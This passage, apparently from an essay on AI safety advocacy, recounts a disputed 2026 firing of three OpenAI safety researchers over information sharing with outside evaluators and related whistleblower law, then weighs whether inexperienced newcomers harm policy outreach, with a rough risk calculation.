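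OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason they were dismissed. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. The company added that it agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning visible to humans, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

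The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a safety proposal before sharing it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang was told she was fired over her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the issue. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

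The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their own account believed. Both sides agree that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt, and those messages might have settled part of the dispute. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice". That may be true for protection against hackers, but the setting also deletes the messages that would be an employee's best defence against a later accusation.

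Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three had shared and with whom. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The law gives people in this position only partial protection. SB 53 covers certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but not those who report it to a private evaluator. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by giving METR staff access similar to an employee's and telling its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model design. An employee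 without such rules would be wise to get permission in writing and keep a copy.

### Should newcomers stay away?

Experienced advocates sometimes worry that a newcomer who exaggerates, or can't answer a basic question, might leave an office unwilling to meet anyone else on the subject. Little of the harm would fall on the newcomer. In 2023, Orpheus thought this worry was reasonable, having met people who said they were interested in AI policy but didn't understand the main dangers. But Orpheus found the culture in Washington "overly protectionistic" towards new efforts and believed it had slowed them down considerably.

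Nobody seems to have published a case in which an AI safety newcomer caused an office to stop meeting other groups. This is only weak reassurance, because staff are polite and an office that stops replying leaves no record. Orpheus and ControlAI's first staff member in Canada both did well with little policy experience, but such accounts are a biased sample because people whose meetings went badly are less likely to write about them.

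Established groups also have a stake in the question, because part of their value to officials and funders comes from being the people whom offices call. A newcomer who gets no help can't tell whether an expert recommends few people to protect a relationship, like the careful intermediary in the vouching example, or to guard their own position.

A fairly high rate of bad meetings might be worth accepting in a large legislature. Suppose that 5% of a newcomer's meetings went so badly that the office refused to see any AI safety group for a year. At Orpheus's success rate, 60 meetings would gain about four strong allies and lose access to three offices. Only about one office in ten was then considering a leading role in AI legislation, so there would be roughly a 73% chance that none of the three lost offices was among them. The trade-off looks much worse for a small group of national-security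 officials who all know each other, or for an international body where everyone could hear about one embarrassing visit within a week.

Newcomers can lower the risk by preparing. Orpheus asked experienced people what mistakes they had made, and recommends practising with policymakers one already knows and starting with meetings where less is at stake. Orpheus would also like established advocates to give newcomers tips and describe specific things that have gone wrong. If an experienced advocate says that a senator's staff are negotiating a bill, the newcomer can wait a month before writing to them. A general warning about harming the field doesn't show newcomers how to do better, and careful people are the most likely to heed it.
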